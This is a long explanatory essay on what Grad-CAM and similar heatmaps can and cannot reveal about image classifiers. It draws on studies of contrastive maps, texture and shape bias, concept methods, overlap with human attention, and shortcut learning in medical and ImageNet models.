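In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) show that a heatmap can highlight a region that supports a class without favouring it over the others. They modified a VGG-19 so that activity in the top left corner of its last feature maps added the same amount to every class score. The probabilities stayed the same, but the Grad-CAM heatmap for a soccer ball moved to the top left corner. Subtracting a rival class's full score cancels such an addition, but Finer-CAM at its default strength would leave 40 per cent of it.

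CASE uses projection instead of simple subtraction. It picks the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients. If *g* is the gradient for the target class and $\bar g$ is that average, CASE uses

$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{g\cdot\bar g}{\bar g\cdot\bar g}\,\bar g$$

Each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result has no component in the direction of the rivals' average, but this can remove too much. Suppose the target's gradients for two channels are 3 and 1, and the rivals' averages are 1 and 0. Subtraction leaves 2 and 1, but projection leaves 0 and 1, even though the target's gradient for the first channel is three times the rivals' average.

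CASE passed the overlap test in every setting, but it did less well in a masking test on VGG-19. Masking the warmest 5 per cent of pixels lowered the network's confidence by an average of 0.132 with CASE and 0.133 with Grad-CAM, practically the same. Two related methods, LayerCAM and Score-CAM, found regions that mattered significantly more, with falls of 0.154 and 0.147. According to the paper's discussion, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE there, but the results table gives it a fall of only 0.102.

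Williamson and colleagues reply that removing the most distinctive region may not lower confidence the most. Shared evidence can matter a great deal. The husky's face, for example, helps rule out "teapot" and, in a network with 1,000 classes, hundreds of other labels. The ordinary and contrastive heatmaps are best read together, since the ordinary one shows what supports the class and the contrastive one shows what separates it from a named rival. However, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), which applied the contrastive idea to a different technique, found that its maps always distinguished the classes but did not always make sense to a person.

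### A husky, a flute and an airliner

Similar heatmaps are less surprising for a husky and a wolf than for two unrelated classes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two maps of one photograph of a husky, the first as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the second as evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, so a map can cover the right object and be just as compatible with an absurd label. Rudin calls them attention maps and does not mention Grad-CAM, so the example doesn't show how often Grad-CAM behaves this way.

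Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can understand directly instead of opaque models explained afterwards. One reason, illustrated by the husky, is that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not reveal how the network uses it. Rudin also criticises showing only the map for the correct class, because readers can't tell whether the maps for every other class look the same. The maps could look the same even for a network that was always wrong. Printing the maps for the runner-up and one unrelated class would let readers check.

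Selvaraju and colleagues had already published a related example, which they interpreted in Grad-CAM's favour. They altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, too slightly for a person to notice, until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and that of "tiger cat" to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat.

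The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, meaning small changes designed to fool a network. That is a fair description if the goal is to locate the animals, but the heatmap can mislead someone who wants to know what the network predicted. A heatmap for "boxer" can look convincing whether the network gives the class 0.40 probability or practically zero, so a well-placed warm region is no evidence that the network assigns the class a high probability.

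Both readings follow from how Grad-CAM works. The probabilities imply that the score for "airliner" was about 46 points above the score for "boxer" and 37 above the score for "tiger cat". The heatmap for "boxer" cannot show that gap, because it uses only the "boxer" score, and rescaling would hide any fall in that score. The heatmap for "airliner" is the most relevant to the mistake, but the researchers' figure does not include it.

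### Location and property

Even a contrastive heatmap shows only a location. A warm patch on a husky's fur may reflect the fur's texture, its colour, the outline of the body or a watermark printed over it. Grad-CAM loses this distinction when it adds up the weighted feature maps. If one channel responds to coarse fur and another to a pointed outline, a contribution of 2 from either channel has the same effect on the heatmap.

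Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated two of these properties, texture and shape, by making images in which they conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the result "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9 per cent. A heatmap warm on the animal's body would not show whether the skin or the silhouette led to a label.

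Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images and considered only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 per cent for people, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16. They then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its answers matched the shape 81 per cent of the time, so what a network relies on depends on its training as well as its architecture.

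*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the earlier conclusion that these networks prefer texture. It points out that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed object outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

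Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time instead of setting properties against each other. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves strong edges, and disrupted local shape by cutting the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the squares. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Texture weakened (%) | Local shape disrupted (%) |
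|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 92.5 | 64.7 |

On this evidence, the older ResNet-50 depended much more on local shape than on texture, and modern training reduced that dependence. The researchers acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial edges, which may themselves confuse a network.

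They also found that networks trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture. A warm patch on a skin lesion and one on a wheat field may therefore reflect different properties, even if both networks have the same architecture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues question whether the conflict images can measure a preference at all (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026). When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, they recognised the shape in only 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. Shape preference is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. Kim, Lee and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine texture.

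The dispute over shape and texture is still open, but all three groups investigated it by altering images and recording the network's predictions. Someone with access to the classifier can do the same for a single warm region, for example by removing its colour or smoothing its texture while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If turning the fur grey barely changes the score, the fur's colour probably mattered little.

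### Concepts as the missing "what"

Concept-based methods try to identify directly which property of the region the network used. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, give the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". A heatmap showed which parts of the image supported the label but not why. CRAFT traced the label to two concepts, which the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". Both are common in pictures of shovels, the second because people wear ski pants to clear snow. The network had apparently treated the lunar soil as dirt and the spacesuit as ski pants.

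CRAFT finds concepts in four steps:

1. Collect images to which the network gives the same label, cut them into smaller crops and record the channel responses to each crop.
2. Find a small number of recurring patterns of channel activity that can be added together in different amounts to approximate all the responses. Each pattern is a concept.
3. Vary the amount of each concept at random and measure how much of the variation in the network's output it accounts for.
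4. Use Grad-CAM or a similar method to show where each concept occurs in a particular image.

The second step uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows patterns to be added but never subtracted. The third step guards against concepts that make sense to people but have little effect on the classifier. However, people still name each pattern by looking at the crops that match it best. "Ski pants" is therefore an interpretation, and the pattern might respond to any creased fabric.

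Fel and colleagues tested whether the concepts help people predict a classifier's labels. Participants studied images with the classifier's labels and an explanation, then predicted its labels for new images. The percentages are averages over three sessions.

| Task | No explanation (%) | Grad-CAM (%) | CRAFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| Types of leaf | 75.2 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
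| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 53.7 | 52.2 |

The husky task comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which a classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. A heatmap that is warm on the ground is a strong hint of this rule, and a concept that shows snow makes it clearer. When participants saw the concepts without their locations, they averaged 84.8 per cent, so they did best when they knew both what the evidence was and where it was.

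The foxes were a harder test because the two species look alike and the images included complicated mistakes by the classifier. None of the explanations in the study clearly helped with them. CRAFT ranks concepts by their effect on the output for one class, so a concept such as "pointed ears" could rank highly for both species without helping anyone predict which label the classifier would choose.

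## When the warm region is where a person would look

People can mean three things when they call a classifier correct. They may mean that it gave this image the right label, which anyone who knows the answer can check without a heatmap. They may mean that it labels new images accurately, which takes a set of test images to measure. Or they may mean that the features it relies on will still go with the class when the images come from somewhere else. A classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow can do well in the first two senses as long as only the wolves stand in snow, but it fails in the third.

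People mostly use heatmaps to judge whether a classifier has the right reasons for its answer. If the heatmap is warm over the animal and blue over the snow, the reasons seem right.

### From a match to a sound classifier

The reasoning behind this impression usually runs as follows:

1. The heatmap marks what the classifier used.
2. The features it used there are the ones a person would use.
3. It will use the same features on other images.
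4. So the classifier is sound.

The heatmap can look perfect even when one of the first three steps is false. Grad-CAM failed at the first step on the network with a dead zone, where it coloured animals that could not affect the class scores. Someone who expected the network to use those animals would have approved of the heatmaps.

Even when a network relies on the same region as a person, it may use that region differently. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tested location and use separately. To test use, they gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to view each image and decide whether it contained an animal. Each image showed between 1 and 100 per cent of the pixels that other people had marked as important, on a background of noise. The researchers ran networks on the same images and compared how people's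 and networks' accuracy rose as more of these pixels appeared. A vision transformer with ordinary training used the pixels less efficiently than people did. The network whose decisions were most like people's, BagNet33, labelled only 63.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly.

Chest X-rays show how the third step can fail. The beam can pass through the patient from front to back or back to front, and the two views look different. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built a training set in which 90 per cent of the pneumonia scans had the same view, then reversed the link between view and diagnosis in the test set. The average training scans of sick and healthy patients differed strongly in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so a network could identify the view from the lungs. Its heatmaps would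 then be warm where a doctor looks for pneumonia, but its predictions would fail on the reversed test set.

Even if all three steps hold, the classifier may give the right features the wrong weight and get the label wrong.

### One bird, four cases

A match between the warm region and where a person would look means little if almost any warm region would count, so the expected region has to be narrow. Bird species are useful for this. *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021) adds gaze recordings to a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. It explains that similar species differ in small, local features that gaze can pinpoint, whereas a bear and a horse differ in many ways.

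A person would look at the colour of the wing to tell a blue grosbeak from a grandala. Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a grosbeak, and the heatmap's target class is whichever label the classifier chose.

If the label is right and the heatmap is warm over the wing, the classifier may have used the wing's colour, but the heatmap doesn't show whether it did, or whether the wing favoured one species over the other. The match with where a person would look is a good reason to change the wing's colour in the photograph and run the classifier again, but it isn't enough evidence to trust the classifier with other grosbeaks.

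If the label is right but the warm region is on the branch, the classifier may have learned that grosbeaks perch on a certain kind of branch. That is a reason to investigate, but not enough to reject the classifier, because the warm cell may get its value from the bird next to it, or the heatmap may be unfaithful.

A wrong label can also come with a well-placed warm region. Suppose the classifier outputs "grandala", and the heatmap for "grandala" is warm only on the wing, where a birdwatcher would also look. A shadow may have hidden the wing's colour, the classifier may never have learned to tell the two colours apart, or someone may have mislabelled the photograph. The heatmap could look the same in all three cases, but if it is faithful, it is evidence that the branch did not cause the error.

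Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to examine mistakes by VGG-16 and traced some of them to ambiguous ImageNet labels. They concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Such a map can make a mistake easier to understand, but it cannot show that the classifier won't repeat it.

If the label is wrong and the warm region is on the branch, it is tempting to blame the branch. Testing that explanation requires the images the classifier got right as well. Suppose 100 photographs of grosbeaks divide up like this:

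| | Wing is warm | Warm region is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong label | 15 | 5 |

The classifier is right on 60 of the 75 photographs with a warm wing and on 20 of the 25 others. That is 80 per cent in both groups, so in this example the position of the warm region has no connection with accuracy. A figure in a paper showing the five errors in the right-hand column could still persuade readers that there is one.

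### Sorting many images by overlap

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, developed a way to sort thousands of images into cases like these. Their method compares two sets of pixels, the set *S* that a map marks as important and the set *G* that a person marked. It calculates three scores:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|}\qquad \mathrm{GTC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|}\qquad \mathrm{SC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}$$

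Zhao and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU) to measure how well maps fit objects. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the person's region that is also warm on the map. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the map's warm region that lies inside the person's. If a wing fills four cells and six cells are warm, including three on the wing, IoU is 3/7 or about 0.43, GTC is 0.75 and SC is 0.5.

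Combining these scores with whether the label was right gives eight patterns. The examples come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Pattern | Label | Scores | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | Almost all of a trailer truck supports "trailer truck" |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High SC, low GTC | A tyre supports "tractor" |
| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | A helmet supports "snowmobile" |
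| Context dependent | Right | High GTC, low SC | A streetcar and its tracks support "streetcar" |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | A moped supports "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | Dogs' faces in a shopping cart support "whippet" |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | A building behind a moped supports "church" |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | A trailer truck and a field support "harvester" |

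In the confuser case, the label is wrong but the map is well placed. The error here is partly due to the labels, since "moped" and "motor scooter" overlap. The whippet example shows a weakness in the person's expected region, which was a box around the shopping cart. The dogs were inside the box, so the map got a high SC even though it marked them instead of the cart.

These maps came from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of an image. Boggust and colleagues found the same eight patterns with Grad-CAM. They warn against comparing scores between methods, because connected regions like Grad-CAM's often score higher than scattered pixels.

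They also showed the sorted images to a dermatologist, who spent half an hour with a network that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. On malignant lesions in the human-aligned group, the dermatologist agreed with the network and remarked that "obviously it does a pretty good job". In other groups, the network had relied on skin at the edge of the picture or on artefacts that appeared only in the benign training images. There were enough of these cases that the dermatologist changed their mind and said, "I would discard the model."

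This evidence comes from one person looking at LIME maps, but the well-placed examples and the artefacts came from the same network. A paper that printed only the well-placed examples would have made the network look sound.

The dermatologist also questioned whether the lesion alone was the right region to expect. Some maps also covered the skin around it. Cancerous cells can extend past a lesion's visible edge, so the network might have been detecting changes that doctors miss, even though these maps looked faulty at first.

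### Plausible and faithful explanations

A person who approves of a heatmap because it covers the wing is judging its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies equally to images.

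Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's opinions of an explanation, because people who knew how the model had reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation. The tests also shouldn't use regions or words that people have marked as correct. These record what the model ought to have used, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may have to mark something else.

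An explanation that helps people can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't show how the system reached its answers.

They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a convincing explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is right. Developers can also train models to produce acceptable maps, so a plausible map does not guarantee that the model's reasoning is acceptable.

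Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and to decide whether it is faithful enough for the intended use.

### Why overlap with the object cannot grade a map

Researchers often score an explanation method by how closely its maps overlap with the labelled object. Draelos and Carin argue that this assumes the classifier used the object, which is what the score should test. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful map marks the tracks and scores lower than an unfaithful map that covers the train. Asking people how well a map fits the object has the same flaw, since they are in effect estimating the overlap by eye.

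Draelos and Carin's own results show that a less faithful method can score higher on overlap. They compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on networks for which HiResCAM is provably exact and Grad-CAM is not, using the threshold that gave each method its best overlap for each class. Grad-CAM had the higher average IoU on both their version of ResNet-34 (31.8 per cent, against 29.1 for HiResCAM) and DenseNet-121 (29.4 per cent, against 28.9).

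When there is independent proof that the map is faithful, overlap gives information about the classifier rather than the map. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM meet this condition only in networks where their maps are provably exact. Draelos and Carin interpret the low HiResCAM scores as a sign that their networks made some use of backgrounds and related objects.

That may be true, but a low IoU can have another cause. Suppose a dog fills 20 cells. If a network uses only three cells, all on the dog's face, the IoU is 3/20, or 0.15. If another network uses 20 cells and only five are on the dog, the IoU is 5/35, or about 0.14. The scores are almost the same, although the first network used only the dog and the second relied mostly on the dog's surroundings. Saliency coverage separates them, at 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

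Because each cell has such a wide receptive field, even perfect saliency coverage doesn't prove that the network ignored the background.

### How far classifiers and people agree

In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with human attention. They used 1,374 pairs of an image and a question about it, for which other researchers had recorded where people looked to find the answer. They then made Grad-CAM maps for a network that answered the same questions. The average rank correlation between the human maps and the Grad-CAM maps was 0.136.

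They considered this surprisingly good for a network with no attention layers and no training on locations. The correlation is still weak, so people's attention was a poor guide to what Grad-CAM marked. The comparison also cannot show whether the network used different regions from people or Grad-CAM marked the wrong ones.

The largest set of human maps for image classifiers comes from an online game called ClickMe. Players mark the parts of an object that matter for recognising it, and a network classifies the object from those parts alone. Fel and colleagues compared these maps with those of 84 networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each correlation by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the players, so 100 per cent means that a network's maps match the human maps as closely as the two halves' maps match each other.

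The best network, DenseNet-121, reached 38 per cent. ConvNeXt, the most accurate classifier at 85.8 per cent, reached only 22 per cent, about the same as the much less accurate BagNet33. As a control, the researchers used the average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture, as the prediction for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks did better than this control.

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same trend in a newer collection of several hundred networks. Agreement peaked with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise and dropped steeply among more accurate networks. So on these benchmarks, agreement with people is a poor sign of accuracy.

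The reason is uncertain. Fel and colleagues suggest that recent networks may have surpassed people at the task, or may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. If they exploit shortcuts, they are accurate on the benchmark but unsound in the third sense. Both studies used maps of how sensitive the network is to each pixel, whereas Grad-CAM estimates contributions, so its heatmaps' agreement with people might be higher or lower than these figures.

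People do not always agree about where to look. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 people as they described photographs and compared the recordings with the attention weights of four captioning networks. The best network reached 89 per cent of the agreement between people, but that agreement was low. The average correlation between two people was about 0.25 to 0.27, and the network's correlation with them was 0.22 to 0.24.

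The two networks whose maps were closest to human gaze also responded least to a change of task. When the instructions changed from describing the scene to saying what a person in it was paying attention to, their maps changed less than people's gaze did. Part of their high score may come from broad maps that suit many situations. These maps showed the attention weights of captioning networks, but a large warm region in the middle of a Grad-CAM heatmap could match human gaze for the same reason.

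### Training classifiers to use the expected region

Evidence is mixed on whether training classifiers to use the same regions as people makes them more accurate or more robust. Training should have this effect if using those regions makes a classifier reliable.

Fel and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result by penalising a network during training for differences between its sensitivity map and the ClickMe map of the same image. For a vision transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4 per cent. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 also improved, but EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement and hardly any accuracy. According to Linsley and colleagues, networks trained this way also respond to adversarial noise more as people do.

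In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) adjusted the attention layers of ViT-B/16 using records of where people look in photographs. The transformer's attention maps became more like the human records on all five measures, and more so than after training on records matched to the wrong photographs. Its accuracy stayed practically the same on ordinary ImageNet images, corrupted versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

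The training method partly explains this, because it penalised changes to the final class token, from which the transformer computes its class scores, and left the last layer untouched. The predicted labels were therefore likely to change little as the maps became more human-looking. That is useful if the aim is to make maps easier to read, but a more human-looking map did not indicate a better classifier here.

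When Knights applied a similar procedure to the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 per cent, and the correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights attributes this to the lack of separate attention layers in convolutional networks. But Fel and colleagues did improve a ResNet-50, so the training procedure may have contributed as much as the architecture.

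In X-ray experiments, Viviano and colleagues tested whether networks with better-placed maps also perform better when conditions change. The table gives results for pneumonia on the test set with the reversed link between disease and view. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the IoU between the network's sensitivity map and the regions that experts marked.

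| Training method | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffling the pixels outside the marked regions | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalising different internal responses to the full and shuffled scans | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalising sensitivity outside the marked regions | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The network with the best AUC had less overlap than the ordinary one, and the network with the most overlap did no better than guessing. When the researchers removed the link between disease and view from the data, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.76, and none of the special methods improved on it.

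In a second X-ray task, detecting an enlarged heart, two methods improved both AUC and overlap, but the highest AUC again came from a network with slightly less overlap than the ordinary one. Across the runs on real X-rays, the researchers found no evidence that AUC and overlap rise together.

They did find a strong relationship in artificial images, where the task was to tell one cross from two and a box in one corner revealed the answer. Networks that stopped using the box had better-placed maps and did better when the box changed corners. A map can expose a shortcut like this because the box and the crosses are in different places. In an X-ray, the shortcut and the signs of disease may both be in the lungs.

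The researchers caution that they used small samples and extreme changes between training and testing, so the relationship may be stronger under other conditions. They did not test Grad-CAM, but its heatmaps also show only locations, so they would have the same difficulty with a shortcut inside the expected region.

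## When the warm region is somewhere unexpected

If a heatmap for "horse" is warm on a line of text in the corner of the photograph, most people conclude that the classifier is flawed. This conclusion needs two assumptions. The classifier must have used the text, and the text must be a bad reason for choosing "horse". Either assumption can be false, so an unexpected warm region has several possible explanations:

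- The classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a photographer's name that happens to appear on many pictures of horses.
- It relies on legitimate context. Tracks are not part of a train, but they are good evidence that the long object above them is one.
- It relies on a real sign of the class that people overlook.
- The map is wrong, and the classifier made little or no use of the region.

Only the shortcut is clearly a fault in the classifier, and the heatmap can look the same in all of these cases.

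### Doctors and nurses

The original Grad-CAM paper describes how heatmaps led to the repair of a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each class from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82 per cent.

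The Grad-CAM heatmaps were warm on people's faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set while keeping the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network reached 90 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set.

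The new heatmaps were warm on a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and on a nurse's short sleeves. Both networks had labelled the picture of the nurse correctly, but the first network's heatmap was warm on the nurse's face.

A warm region over the face could mean that the network was responding to gender, age, glasses or expression. The evidence for gender came from the heatmaps together with the pattern of mistakes and the composition of the training pictures. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM could also have put the warm region in the wrong place.

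A network retrained on more balanced pictures did better, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the heatmaps. This supports the gender explanation but doesn't show that gender alone was the cause, since the new pictures may also have differed in clothing or setting. The paper doesn't report separate accuracy for men and women, or state explicitly that the 82 and 90 per cent come from the same test set.

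The first network probably used other cues besides gender. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on 85.5 per cent of pictures like those in the training set, but on only 50 per cent of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the network scored its 82 per cent on a test set like that, it must also have used other evidence.

### Shortcuts found with other kinds of map

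Draelos and Carin open their paper on Grad-CAM's flaws with two well-known shortcuts used by classifiers: copyright marks on pictures of horses and metal tokens in chest X-rays. Researchers found both using methods other than Grad-CAM.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the marks on the horse photos with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the class score among the inputs of each layer in turn, until every pixel has a share. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that is not a neural network.

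About a fifth of the horse photographs in the PASCAL VOC 2007 collection carried a source tag, and one classifier's maps were warm on the tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the competition's organisers and participants had missed the tags for many years. A neural network's map for the same task was warm on the horse and rider, so not every classifier learns to use a tag in the training data as a shortcut.

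The metal token example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). Radiology technicians place these tokens on the patient when they take the X-ray. The researchers applied class activation mapping to a network they had trained to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. They used separate networks to detect pneumonia, so the maps show that tokens reveal the hospital but don't show that a pneumonia classifier used them.

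Knowing the hospital would have helped predict pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same set, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

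Removing the tokens would not have stopped the network from telling the hospitals apart. On average, 35.7 of the 49 cells in its map were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95 per cent certainty. The example heatmaps didn't make this clear because the researchers had adjusted them so that only the most influential regions stood out. Someone who saw only the warm token might crop the corners and wrongly assume that this had solved the problem.

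DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used Expected Gradients, which gives each pixel a value by comparing the image with many reference images. They trained networks in the same way as several recent papers, taking the COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites and the others from one American hospital. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, image edges and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. On X-rays from new hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

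A more recent paper, *Development and evaluation of a deep learning system*, did use Grad-CAM. It describes a ResNet-50 that screens wide-field photographs of the eye. The heatmaps were warm mainly on the eyelids. After software removed the eyelids and other artefacts, the heatmaps were warmer on the lesions. The paper treats this as clear proof that the removal worked, but it shows only a few images. Rescaling could also have made the lesions redder once the eyelids were gone, even if the lesions contributed no more to the score.

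### Context that belongs with the object

Other surroundings are harder to judge than a copyright tag, which has nothing to do with horses. In another group of horse photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues found maps that were warm on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. Hurdles are reasonable evidence for a horse at a showjumping event, but they could mislead the classifier at an athletics track. Similarly, water is good evidence for a sailing boat, but a classifier that relies on it could miss a boat on a trailer.

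Whether context is legitimate therefore depends on where people will use the classifier. Zech and colleagues give the example of a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learned to detect the tube might be accurate at every hospital, yet it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

Whether a warm region is unexpected also depends on the task. In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), a network that classified portraits had maps that were warm on the hair, and hair colour was a known bias in the data. In the reverse experiment, hair colour was the label, so a person would expect the hair to be warm.

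### Evidence that people overlook

A classifier can be accurate on image fragments that mean nothing to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They masked one pixel at a time, always the one whose removal reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5 per cent of the pixels were left. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet18 and of four people, who saw 100 of the masked images.

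| | Whole image (%) | Chosen 5% of pixels (%) | Random 5% of pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 trained on whole images | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 |
| ResNet18 trained on the same kind of fragment | – | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| People | about 94 | 19.2 | – |

The second row suggests that the fragments contain patterns that also hold for new photographs from the same collection. But the original network selected the pixels that best supported its own label, so the selection may have given the new network some information about the label.

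Carter and colleagues ran a similar test with an Inception v3 network on ImageNet. On average, about 9 per cent of an image was enough for the network to predict a label with at least 90 per cent confidence. For a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. These pixels were enough to produce the label, but the network may also use the pizza itself when the whole image is shown.

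The researchers call this behaviour overinterpretation and regard it as a fault, because images from another source may lack the regularities. They also warn against explanation methods biased towards what people expect, because a sensible-looking map of such a network would hide the problem.

Medical images also contain signals that specialists overlook. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could tell without error whether a Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. They discovered the reason only when they went through the images by hand. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with light and dark reversed. The signal was real, but it came from the equipment rather than the patients' lungs.

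A heatmap might look equally odd whether the classifier relies on a shortcut or on an overlooked sign of disease, which would be much more valuable. The dermatologist in Boggust and colleagues' study suggested that the skin around a lesion might hold such a sign. *CAMEO* (2026) cites an earlier classifier that was trained on skin images with the lesion erased and still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists. The paper counts this as an extreme shortcut. The classifier must have used evidence from outside the erased area, but its score alone doesn't show whether that evidence came from the skin, the camera or a ruler in the picture.

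The results in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) are similarly hard to interpret. Networks that labelled whole images of cancer tissue with up to 98.7 per cent accuracy still got between 82 and 90 per cent right from crops of 20 by 20 pixels. The paper suggests that the networks may be using cues with no medical meaning, but disease could change the colour and texture of even a small piece of tissue.

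### When the map is at fault

Grad-CAM can also produce a strange heatmap when the classifier used the right region. In Draelos and Carin's chest scans, for example, it marked the heart instead of the lungs.

Birchfield tested Grad-CAM on a network with a planted shortcut, a white square in the corner that indicated "automobile". When the test pictures contained the square, the heatmap was always warmest in that corner. When they didn't, it was still warmest there in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for a simpler saliency map. Birchfield considers this an advantage of Grad-CAM because the heatmap reveals the shortcut even in pictures without the square. Such a heatmap is useful for detecting a problem with the network, but it is misleading as an explanation of the individual picture, which had no square to raise the score.

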